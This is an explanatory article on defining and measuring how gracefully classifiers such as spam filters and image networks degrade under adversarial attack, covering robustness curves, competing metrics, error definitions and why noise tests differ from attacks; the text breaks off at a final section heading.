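# Graceful degradation under attack: defining and measuring the robustness of classifiers

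## What graceful degradation under attack means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Other classifiers check fingerprints at a login or look for break-ins in network traffic. In all these uses, some of the people who supply the inputs want the classifier to be wrong. Under one definition, a classifier is more robust if its performance falls more gradually as an attacker who adapts to it grows stronger. Engineers call a gradual fall graceful degradation.

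Several real spam filters score a message by adding up points for the words in it. Each word on the filter's list has a number, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. A learning algorithm sets these numbers by training on messages that people have labelled. For example, a filter might give "pills" 3 points, "discount" 2 and "seminar" minus 3, and mark a message as spam when the total is above zero. An advert containing "pills" and "discount" scores 5 and goes to the spam folder. The spammer then changes "pills" to "pi11s", which a human reader still understands but which is not on the filter's list, and the score drops to 2. Adding "seminar" at the foot of the message lowers the score to minus 1, and the advert reaches the inbox. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call the misspelling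 "bad word obfuscation" and the added word "good word insertion".

The filter can let a spam message into the inbox (a false negative) or send a legitimate message to the spam folder (a false positive). The owner can lower the rate of one error by moving the threshold, but this raises the rate of the other. The spammer's rewriting raises the false negative rate but not the false positive rate, because the legitimate mail is unchanged. Both rates matter for judging robustness, because a filter that marks everything as spam lets no attack through but is useless. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, point out that false positive (false alarm) rates as low as 0.01 or 0.001 still cause trouble in intrusion detection, where harmless events far outnumber attacks. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, a rate of 0.001 means about a hundred false alarms for each attack.

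Rewriting a message is an example of evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained classifier. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data the classifier learns from. A filter that retrains on recent mail is open to poisoning, since a spammer can send messages just to shift the points. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Biggio and colleagues use the older words "exploratory" and "causative" for roughly the same division. The vocabulary is still under revision. NIST is taking comments until December 18, 2026 on a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and colleagues (2026), which again sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

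Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. For example, a spammer might know which words the filter counts but not how many points each carries. Attackers rarely have full knowledge in practice, but evaluators assume they do in order to measure the worst case.

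An adaptive attacker chooses inputs or data in response to the particular classifier and its defences. This does not require full knowledge of either. For example, a spammer can adapt to a mail provider's filter without seeing its weights by opening an account with the provider, sending ten versions of an advert to it and keeping the one that reaches the inbox.

### Why ordinary testing gives no information about attack

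The usual way to test a classifier is to collect labelled examples, train on one part and measure the errors on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results. Biggio and colleagues explain that both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier receives in use will follow the same distribution as the collected data. This may be close enough to true for a program that recognises handwritten postcodes, but a spammer deliberately breaks the assumption by changing messages in whatever way the filter handles worst.

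A test set full of real spam doesn't get around this problem, because spammers wrote those messages to beat the filters that were running at the time. A new filter trained on the same collection has been trained on many examples of "pi11s" and counts the word heavily towards spam, so it will do well on the old trick. It has different weak spots, and no message in the collection was written to exploit them. Cárdenas and Baras repeat a joke that a test collection "never tried to evade your classifier"; the joke is about Reuters-21578, a standard set of news stories for testing text classifiers.

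They instead want to measure performance under the worst attack that the attacker could feasibly mount. In their small example, the attacker controls only the share of events that are attacks. An alarm goes off for 75 per cent of attacks and 50 per cent of harmless events, and a human operator decides when to check the logs, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose the operator checks whenever the alarm sounds. On a test log in which half the events are attacks, the operator is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. If attacks become very rare, however, the error climbs towards 50 per cent, because almost all events are then harmless and half of those set off the alarm. Now suppose the operator leaves the logs unchecked one time in five, at random, and follows the alarm otherwise. The error is then 40 per cent, which is higher than 37.5 per cent, but the attacker cannot raise it by changing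 the share of attacks.

A spammer has far more freedom than this, and nobody can predict which attacks a filter will meet. Biggio and colleagues therefore propose a what-if analysis, in which the designer simulates attacks against the filter before deployment and measures the damage. The alternative is the long-standing arms race in spam filtering, where the spammer finds a way through, the designer collects the new messages and retrains, and the spammer starts again. Simulation slows each round of this race because the attacker needs more time and skill to find a hole that the designer missed, but it does not end the race. The results cover only the attacks that the designer thought to simulate.

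### Where the phrase comes from

Graceful degradation is an old idea in the engineering of fault-tolerant systems. Users of a fully fault-tolerant machine notice nothing when a component breaks. A machine that degrades gracefully loses some capability with each fault but keeps working. For example, one design for mechanical actuators (the parts that push or turn things) replaces a single large element with many small ones, so that a jam in one element slightly reduces the actuator's force instead of stopping it. Engineers call a system brittle when it performs acceptably up to some limit and then fails suddenly.

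The analogy with classifiers is imperfect because an attacker can choose to target whatever would do the most damage, while components that fail through wear or bad luck are not chosen that way. For example, a spammer who knows the filter targets the words with the most points.

Researchers began to treat this as a problem of its own in 2004. In January of that year, John Graham-Cumming showed the MIT Spam Conference that one learning filter could be used to discover which words to add to a message to get it past another. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues that year described adversarial classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and found that a spam filter designed with the adversary's moves in mind could clearly outperform one designed without them. Some later work measured robustness by the number of features an attacker has to change, which for a spam filter means the number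 of words. In 2009, Aleksander Kolcz and Choon Hui Teo proposed raising that number by spreading the points as evenly as possible over the words, so that changing a few words would not be enough. They also recognized that a filter with flattened points may do worse on ordinary mail.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli took up that proposal in 2010, testing whether combining several classifiers would spread the points. They plotted performance against attack strength, the maximum number of words the spammer may change, and remarked that "the more graceful its decrease, the more robust the classifier", though they said this was not the focus of their work. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues included the idea in a general method for evaluating security. The designer repeats the simulated attack, allowing more word changes each time, and records the classifier's performance. This time they wrote that "the more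 graceful its decrease, the more robust the classifier is to the considered ...". In their experiment, every spam message got through when the spammer could change 30 to 50 words.

The last few words, which are new, limit the verdict to one attack. A filter whose performance declines gradually when a spammer changes words may still fail abruptly when the spammer moves the text into an image. The sentence also defines gracefulness only by comparing one classifier with another, which leaves open how to express it as a number and what to conclude when two curves cross.

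Official guidance now uses similar language. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can maintain its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". NIST adapted the definition from a 2022 international technical specification.

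An evaluator could not test a system against this definition as written, because it doesn't specify an attacker, a unit of attack strength, a measure of performance, or the point at which a decline stops being graceful. The "or" also allows a system to qualify by withstanding adverse events, with no requirement on how it degrades. "Safely" adds a separate requirement, since a filter under attack might fail by letting spam in or by blocking messages about hospital appointments, and the two are not equally safe. NIST did not set out to write a test. The framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment in each context, and a revised version is in progress. To turn the definition into a test, someone has to specify the missing details. A test for a spam filter might measure the share of spam caught, with at most one legitimate message in a thousand lost, against a spammer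 who knows all the points and may change up to twenty words.

Anyone who reports results against the framework should also be careful with the word "robustness". NIST defines it separately from resilience, as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". By that definition, a robust system's performance hardly falls at all, and a graceful decline counts as resilience. Biggio and colleagues instead treat a gradual decline as the sign of robustness.

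### Three shapes of the curve

A robustness curve plots a classifier's performance under the most damaging attack allowed at each attack strength. At strength zero there is no attack, so the curve starts at the clean performance, which is what an ordinary test measures. From there it can stay level or fall, but it cannot rise, because a spammer who is allowed to change twenty words can still choose to change only ten.

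Imagine three filters, each of which catches 98 per cent of spam when nobody is attacking. An ordinary test could not tell them apart. Under attack they might behave like this:

| Words the spammer may change | Early collapse | Plateau, then cliff | Steady slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 30% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 5% | 96% | 85% |
| 10 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| 20 | 0% | 10% | 48% |
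| 40 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A filter is likely to collapse early if it gives nearly all its points to a few words, because a spammer can misspell two of them and get most of the spam through. Such a filter may look excellent in the laboratory because those few words separate old spam from old legitimate mail so well.

A filter's performance stays nearly flat and then collapses when nearly all spam messages need about the same number of changes to get through. Below that number the attack achieves almost nothing, but a little above it almost every message passes. An evaluator who stops testing too soon can miss the collapse. Somebody who tests this filter with allowances of two, five and ten words will record 97, 96 and 95 per cent and may well conclude that the filter is safe, even though allowing a few more words would make it fail.

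On the steady slope, messages differ widely in how many changes it takes to get them past the filter. Some get through after two changes, while others are still caught after twenty. The filter misses a little more spam each time the attackers improve, but the owner can see this happening and has time to respond while the filter still catches much of the rest. "Graceful degradation" describes this shape best.

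Whether a filter that degrades steadily is better than one that fails suddenly depends on how strong the attackers are likely to be. Spammers can change only so many words before an advert becomes unreadable and sells nothing. If that limit is ten words, the filter that fails suddenly is better, because its detection rate collapses only beyond the limit. It catches 95 per cent of spam under the worst attack, compared with 72 per cent for the steady filter. If the limit is twenty words, the steady filter is better, catching 48 per cent compared with 10.

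The height at which the curve starts also matters. A filter that ignores the text and sends one message in ten to the spam folder at random will catch about 10 per cent of spam at every attack strength. Its curve is level, but it catches too little spam to be useful.

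## Writing the definition down

When Biggio and colleagues wrote of a more or less graceful decrease, they were comparing two curves. To pin down one curve, an evaluator has to choose a measure of performance and a set of attacks, and give each attack a strength in some unit. Write P(a) for the classifier's performance under attack a. The robustness curve is then

V(s) = the lowest value of P(a) over all attacks a of strength at most s.

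Doing nothing counts as an attack of strength zero, so V(0) is the clean performance. V never rises as s grows, because a larger s only adds attacks to the set over which the minimum is taken. If a measured curve does rise, the search for attacks was faulty. Some papers draw the curve upside down, as Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) do in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, where they plot the share of errors, which rises from the clean error towards 1.

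### From attacks to distances

If the performance measure is accuracy, a single number for each input is enough to draw the curve. The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about it. It is zero if the classifier is already wrong, and infinite if no change will do. An attacker who may spend up to s on each input beats exactly those inputs whose distance is s or less. Therefore

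V(s) = the share of inputs whose minimal adversarial distance is greater than s.

Evaluators call this share the robust accuracy at strength s. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) start from this version of the definition in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

For a finite test set, the worst attack overall gives the same result as the worst change for each input, provided the attacker can choose each change separately. A spammer who has to add the same ten words to every advert, or divide a hundred hours among all of them, can't do that and may get fewer messages past the filter than the distances suggest. With infinitely many possible inputs, the two versions agree only under further technical conditions, which *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) works out.

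The curve also doesn't account for how hard a change is to find. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that, under definitions of this kind, a successful change counts as long as it exists, even if no computer could find it in a reasonable time. These definitions also assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier, the true classes and the distribution of the data. Real attackers will therefore usually do worse than V(s) implies.

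One small convention matters for the examples below. At a strength exactly equal to an input's distance, the attack succeeds.

### The area under the curve

Suppose a test set has ten inputs. Each input adds ten percentage points to the height of the curve from strength zero up to its own minimal adversarial distance. The area under the curve therefore consists of ten horizontal strips, each a tenth high and as long as one input's distance. Their total area is a tenth of the sum of the distances, so the area under the curve equals the mean minimal adversarial distance and has the same unit as attack strength.

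When strength comes in whole steps, such as words, the area becomes a sum of heights. Diochnos and colleagues prove this version for inputs made of bits. Suppose three spam messages need one, two and six word changes to get past a filter. The filter catches all three at strength 0, two at strength 1, one at each of the strengths 2 to 5, and none at 6. The heights are 1, 2/3 and four times 1/3, which add up to 3, the mean of one, two and six.

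This identity connects two seemingly different measures of robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. For a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, that average equals the area under the accuracy curve.

However, the mean gives little information about the shape of the curve. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the distances are so close together that the mean is roughly the strength at which half the inputs survive. In the example of three messages, two get through after two changes, but the message that needs six raises the mean to 3. A single input on which no attack succeeds makes the mean infinite.

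The usual remedy is to cap the attack strength. The Robustness Index in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), for instance, is the average accuracy under attack between strength zero and a chosen maximum. This amounts to treating every distance beyond the maximum as equal to the maximum. It removes the infinities, but which classifier scores higher can depend on the maximum the evaluator chooses.

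Even a finite mean can be a misleading measure of robustness. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied the average distance within which a proof rules out any successful attack. They showed that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average, and that the average is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy inputs. Using training methods that included discarding hard examples, they achieved the best average then known on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

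### The distance for a linear classifier

Most classifiers have no known formula for the minimal distance, but for a linear classifier we can derive one in a few lines. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. This total, called the score, is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The spam filter that adds up points for words is an example.

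Changing the input by v changes the score by w·v. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points straight along w (or straight against it) moves the score furthest, by the length of the change times the length of w. To flip the answer, the attacker has to bring the score to zero. The smallest change that does so has length

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the weights are 3 and 4, for example, ‖w‖ is 5, and an input with a score of 10 lies at distance 2. Doubling the weights and the constant doubles every score and leaves every distance as it was, so a high score is not by itself a sign of robustness.

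This formula measures a change by its straight-line (Euclidean) length. Göpfert and colleagues give the formulas for two other common measures. If strength is the sum of the changes to all features, the attacker does best to change only the feature with the heaviest weight, and the distance is 10/4 = 2.5. If strength is the largest change to any single feature, the attacker does best to change all the features at once, and the distance is 10/(3 + 4), or about 1.4. The first of these formulas explains why Kolcz and Teo wanted to spread a spam filter's points evenly over many words. For a given score, lowering the heaviest weight increases the distance.

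For a given linear classifier, switching between these measures multiplies every distance by the same constant, so the curve stretches or shrinks horizontally but keeps its shape. The constant depends on the classifier's weights, so switching can still change which of two linear classifiers ranks as more robust.

With a curved decision boundary, the measure of attack strength can determine whether accuracy falls gradually or all at once. Göpfert and colleagues take a classifier whose boundary is a parabola and place a handful of points at Euclidean distance exactly 1 from it. When strength is measured by Euclidean length, accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero at strength 1. On the other two measures, the same classifier loses accuracy on the same points in several steps. A claim that a classifier degrades gracefully is therefore incomplete unless it states how strength is measured.

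### Four readings of "graceful"

Even with the curve fixed, people mean different things when they call its fall graceful. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each classify all ten inputs in their test sets correctly when nobody is attacking. Every distance is 1.0 for A, while the distances for B run from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2.

| Attack strength | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
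| just below 1.0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Against any attacker who cannot reach strength 1.0, A is never worse than B and usually better, even though B has the larger area and most people would say that B degrades more gracefully.

**Higher everywhere.** On this reading, one classifier is more graceful than another if its curve is at least as high at every attack strength and higher at some. When this holds, the choice between them doesn't depend on the attacker's strength. This reading can't rank A and B because their curves cross, and Scionis and colleagues argue that rankings of real models are unstable for the same reason. It also ignores the curve's shape. A third classifier with all ten distances at 2.0 would match or beat B at every strength, even though it would collapse all at once.

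**Bounded slope.** Engineers who design controllers and verify software usually take robustness to mean that a small disturbance does only a small amount of harm. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this as "bounded disturbances have bounded effects". They assign each disturbance a size and require the system's deviation from normal behaviour to stay within some function of that size, where the function is zero at zero. They also require the effect of a temporary disturbance to fade with time. A robustness curve has no time axis, so only the first requirement applies to it.

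*Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2014) uses a stricter rule for machines that turn one string into another. For some fixed number K, the output may change by at most K times as much as the input. The paper describes a small machine that breaks this rule for every K, because changing the first letter of its input changes every letter of its output. The change in output therefore grows with the length of the string.

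For a robustness curve, the matching rule is that performance falls by at most K(t − s) between any two strengths s and t, with s below t. A large share of the inputs therefore cannot have distances within the same narrow band of strengths. A fails for every K because all ten of its inputs drop out at the same point. B also fails if the rule is applied strictly, because any finite test set produces a curve with steps. If the evaluator allows for one step of ten points, B passes with K equal to 50 percentage points per unit of strength.

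The rule needs to cover every pair of strengths. Suppose an evaluator measures only the fall from clean performance, requiring that V(0) − V(s) be at most K times s. Then A passes with K equal to 100 points per unit, because it loses nothing before strength 1.0 and 100 points there. Every classifier that loses nothing up to some positive strength passes this weaker test for some K, however steeply it collapses later. Oddly, the strict rule rejects the classifier with all its distances at 2.0 but accepts B, which does no better at any strength.

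*Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) is an example of the slope reading in practice. The paper tests a defence for brain-inspired computing hardware in robots against two attacks, one at three strengths and the other at four, and credits the defence with "a more graceful degradation profile". At the strongest setting of one attack, 93.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against the undefended model and 35.4 per cent against the defended one. This is a large difference in height, but a claim about slope also requires comparing the models at the weaker settings.

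The evaluator can require performance to stay at or above a chosen floor for every attack strength up to a chosen limit, S. Because performance never rises as the attack gets stronger, checking it at S is enough. B passes and A fails with a floor of 50 per cent up to strength 1.0, but the results reverse with a floor of 80 per cent up to strength 0.9, where B's performance is only 60 per cent.

A floor makes sense where a classifier that performs below some level is useless to its owner. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a program that saves staff time by reading handwriting to sort mail. If it gets more than 5 per cent wrong, its mistakes outweigh the time saved. They ask for "graceful degradation" and score a classifier by the area under its curve up to the attack strength where performance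 first drops below the floor.

With a floor of 50 per cent, B's accuracy stays above the floor until strength 1.2 and A's only until 1.0. But the area up to those points is 0.9 for B and 1.0 for A, so A scores higher even though B has the larger total area. McCoppin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they set the floor at 70 per cent and compared image classifiers trained on attacked images. The model trained against changes of size 0.5 scored higher than models trained against larger changes, because training against larger changes improved accuracy mostly at strengths where it was already below 70 per cent and reduced it at the low strengths that counted towards the score.

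A floor sets a minimum accuracy only up to S, so a classifier can pass with 95 per cent accuracy up to S and zero just beyond it. The result is therefore useful only to the extent that the choice of S is justified.

**A fixed share of clean performance.** *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, defines robustness as performance under attack divided by performance without it. The ratio is specific to a classifier, data set and manipulation, and the user chooses the performance measure. The definition assumes that clean performance is above zero and that an attack usually lowers it. Using the worst attack at each strength s extends the ratio to a whole curve, V(s)/V(0). An evaluator might then require that a classifier keep 90 per cent of its clean performance up to a chosen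 strength.

A and B both start at 100 per cent, so for them the ratio is just the height of the curve. The ratio can mislead when classifiers start at different heights. Suppose one falls from 50 to 45 per cent under attack and another from 95 to 76 per cent. The first scores higher because it keeps 90 per cent of its clean performance while the second keeps 80 per cent, but the second still classifies more inputs correctly under attack. If there are two equally common classes, the first was no better than a coin toss even before the attack. Subtracting instead of dividing also favours the first classifier, which loses 5 points while the second loses 19.

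The ratio is useful for comparing models with different clean accuracies. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this by dividing each model's whole curve by its clean accuracy before taking the area. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what fraction of a model's ability survives an attack, but someone choosing a filter also needs to see V(0) and V(s).

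### Why a constant answer looks perfect

A classifier that ignores its input does well on all four readings. Suppose a filter marks every message as legitimate, and 60 of the 100 messages in a test set are legitimate. Its accuracy is 60 per cent at every attack strength, so its slope is zero and it keeps all of its clean performance. It meets any floor up to 60 per cent, and a filter whose accuracy eventually falls to zero cannot be more accurate at every attack strength. Its mean distance is infinite, because no rewriting of a legitimate message can make the filter misclassify it.

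*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the attacker can turn any input into any other, a constant function, like this useless filter, has the lowest error under the most common definition. If a classifier can give both answers, such an attacker can always find an input that produces the wrong one. A classifier that always predicts the larger class is wrong only on the smaller one.

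Gracefulness therefore needs a second requirement, such as a minimum performance on clean inputs. Another option is to count only performance above chance. McCoppin and colleagues describe an earlier measure, the accuracy-robustness area, that does this by taking the area between the curve and the accuracy of random guessing. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure when the classes are equally common.

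### What counts as an error

Every distance so far depends on what counts as the classifier being wrong about a changed input. Researchers have used several definitions, which Diochnos and colleagues sort by what each compares the classifier's new answer with.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if the answer on the changed input differs from | Height of the curve at strength zero |
|---|---|---|
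| Prediction change | the classifier's answer on the original input | 100% |
| Corrupted instance | the true class of the original input | clean accuracy |
| Error region | the true class of the changed input | clean accuracy |

The three definitions agree when the classifier labeled the original correctly and the change doesn't alter the true class. For example, an advert is still an advert after "pills" is replaced with "pi11s". If the filter caught the original but misses the new version, the attack has succeeded under all three definitions.

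The corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions can disagree when the classifier gets the original input wrong. Such an input has distance zero under the corrupted-instance definition, but under prediction change it counts as robust until the attacker flips the classifier's answer. A constant classifier scores 100 per cent under prediction change at every attack strength, however many inputs it gets wrong, because its answer never changes. This is why *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) has to exclude constant functions from its theorem that, in certain spaces, small changes can flip the answer on almost every input.

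The definitions also disagree when the change alters the true class. Suppose a spammer rewrites an advert so heavily that it becomes a harmless appointment reminder, and the filter lets it through. The filter has classified the new message correctly, so the attack has failed under the error-region definition, but it has succeeded under the other two. For the same reason, a classifier that is right about every possible input has infinite distances under the error-region definition and may have small ones under the others. Pydi and Jog add that, under the corrupted-instance definition, no classifier can have zero error at strength s unless the two classes lie at least 2s apart. At higher strengths, part of the fall in the curve would occur with any classifier.

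The disagreement can be large. In one setting that Diochnos and colleagues study, each input is a random list of 100 switches, and the true class is "yes" if every switch in a certain group is on. If the group has 20 switches, a random input belongs to "yes" about once in a million times, so a training sample of several thousand inputs will almost certainly contain no "yes" examples. Their learning algorithm begins with the rule that all 100 switches must be on, and drops a switch only when a "yes" example shows that it isn't needed. Without one, it keeps the whole rule and answers "no" to practically everything, which in ordinary testing is wrong only about once in a million times.

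To change this classifier's answer, an attacker has to turn on every switch that is off, so the mean distance under prediction change is about 50. It is almost the same under the corrupted-instance definition. But to make the classifier wrong about the changed input, the attacker only has to turn on the switches that are off among the 20 that matter, about 10 on average. The true class then becomes "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The mean error-region distance is therefore about 10, and a classifier that almost always answers "no" looks five times as robust under the other two definitions.

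Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the changed input. But applying it requires the true class of every changed input, and a test set has labels only for the originals. Evaluators therefore usually keep the original label, which is the corrupted-instance definition, and try to allow only changes that cannot alter the true class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial example, along with the condition that the classifier was right about the original.

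For a spam filter, the condition limits how strong an attack can be on the strength axis. Once the spammer has changed so many words that the message no longer advertises anything, the filter is right to let it through, and counting that as an error would make the filter look worse than it is.

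## Why noise tests and shifted data do not measure it

A classifier can do well on test inputs with added random noise, and on data from a different source, and still fail against a weak attacker. These two tests therefore can't replace a robustness curve, although they can reveal real weaknesses. They take less work because measuring the curve requires the evaluator to look for a damaging change to every test input.

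### Three error rates

All three tests concern E, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses E to define both robustness to noise and robustness to attack, and robustness to shifted data can be defined the same way.

| | Random noise | Shifted data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | chance that a test input plus noise lands in E | chance that an input from a second source lies in E | chance that some point of E lies within distance s of a test input |
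| What the evaluator fixes in advance | the type and size of the noise | the second data set | the changes the attacker may make |
| Who picks the changed input | nobody, since it is random | nobody who is aiming at this classifier | an attacker who can see the classifier |

The attack error is 1 − V(s). For a spam filter, a noise test might replace ten random words in each message, and a shift test might use next year's mail. An attacker instead reads the filter's list of points, then replaces the ten words that matter most.

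An attacker of strength s could make any change that random noise of size at most s makes, so accuracy under that noise is an upper limit on robust accuracy at strength s. Robust accuracy can be far below that limit, especially when the input has many features.

### The linear case

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a linear classifier labels such a picture correctly and the picture lies 0.5 from the boundary, so that an attacker needs a change of length 0.5. Spread evenly over the whole picture, that is about 0.009 per value.

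Now add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every feature independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical length of the whole change is 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7. But only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary affects the answer. That part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation 0.5, however many features there are, and it exceeds 0.5 only 16 per cent of the time. The rest of the noise moves the input parallel to the boundary, which changes nothing. In general,

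noise error = Φ(−distance/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation per feature and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve number falls below t.

The square root of the dimension comes from the same geometry. In d dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√d of its length pointing towards the boundary, so it has to be about √d times as long as the attacker's change to move the input equally far in that direction. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55.

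Noise also distorts the shape of the curve. Suppose every test input lies exactly 0.5 from the boundary:

| Noise per feature (σ) | Typical length of the noise | Correct under noise | Correct under an attack of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | over 99.99% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 97.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 84.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 55.4 | 69.1% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 110.9 | 59.9% | 0% |

The robustness curve of the same classifier stays at 100 per cent until strength 0.5 and then drops to zero. Under noise, its accuracy falls gradually because the part of the noise that points towards the boundary varies from one draw to the next. An evaluator who plotted the noise results might well report graceful degradation.

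### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how much the boundary can curve before the argument fails. It also studies a semi-random setting between noise and attack, in which m directions are drawn at random from the d-dimensional input space and the attacker looks for the shortest damaging change that combines only those directions. With m = 1 this is a change in a random direction, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack.

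For a linear classifier, the shortest change in the semi-random setting is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. An attacker restricted to a random 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long. Noise that is mostly random can still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

The same factor holds, up to constants, when the boundary curves only slightly. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it; a smaller ball means a sharper bend. The curvature their proof allows shrinks in proportion to m/d, so the condition is strictest for pure noise in many dimensions. They tested the prediction on four combinations of image network and data set, with m ranging from the full dimension down to 1 per cent of it. The average lengths were between 0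 and 10 per cent above the prediction. They did not estimate the curvature, which is difficult in high dimensions, but the boundary looked nearly flat in the two-dimensional slices they drew, except where two boundaries met.

### What noise errors imply about attacks

Ford and colleagues use the linear formula in reverse. If noise causes errors on an image with probability μ, the nearest error of a linear classifier lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from that image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, that distance is 0.23, although the noisy images lie about 5.54 from the original.

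Ford and colleagues compared the linear prediction with the closest errors that an attack could find for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For most images, the distance to the closest error found was near the predicted distance. They conclude that nearby errors need no special explanation, such as a strangely shaped boundary, because a network that makes some mistakes in heavy noise should have errors about as close as those the attacks find.

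They also give a version that holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns noisy images instead of clean ones. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape can put the errors further away. The limit follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much probability a region must gain when it expands by a fixed distance.

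An evaluator who sees errors under noise can therefore infer that an attacker would find errors close to typical noisy images. The reverse inference, from few noise errors to robustness, is much weaker. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For a linear classifier and σ = 0.1, that bound implies that the nearest error is at least 0.27 away. A million copies without a mistake would raise that distance only to about 0.45. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with σ = 0.6, the nearest error could be more than 5 away only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

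If the boundary is not flat, even a tiny error rate under noise does not guarantee that the nearest error is far away, because a thin spike of errors can reach almost to the image while taking up hardly any volume. In one example from Ford and colleagues, noise made a network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The linear formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

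Robustness to attack can increase while robustness to noise falls. Ford and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that other researchers had trained on attacked images (adversarial training). It resisted small changes to each pixel better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2 per cent, against 96.9 per cent for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with large ones.

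*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities for 229 models. These are three of its results for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount up to 0.03, and the attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
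| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The first and last models differ by two points under noise and by 46 points under attack. The noise column also includes only the images that a model classifies correctly without noise, while the attack column includes all of them. If we count the initial mistakes as errors in the noise column too, the ordinary model is right on about 92.6 per cent of noisy images and the attack-trained model on 83.5 per cent. The noise test then ranks the ordinary model higher, which is the wrong order for a buyer who expects attacks.

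Noise tests still provide a useful warning and need little computation. Ford and colleagues ran them on several published defences that had only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, and none of these defences improved accuracy under noise. A defence that seems to stop attacks but doesn't improve accuracy under noise is worth examining further, although the digit network shows that the warning can be false. A method called randomised smoothing also uses noise to produce a certificate, but the certificate covers a new classifier built from the original's answers under noise.

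### Between the average and the worst case

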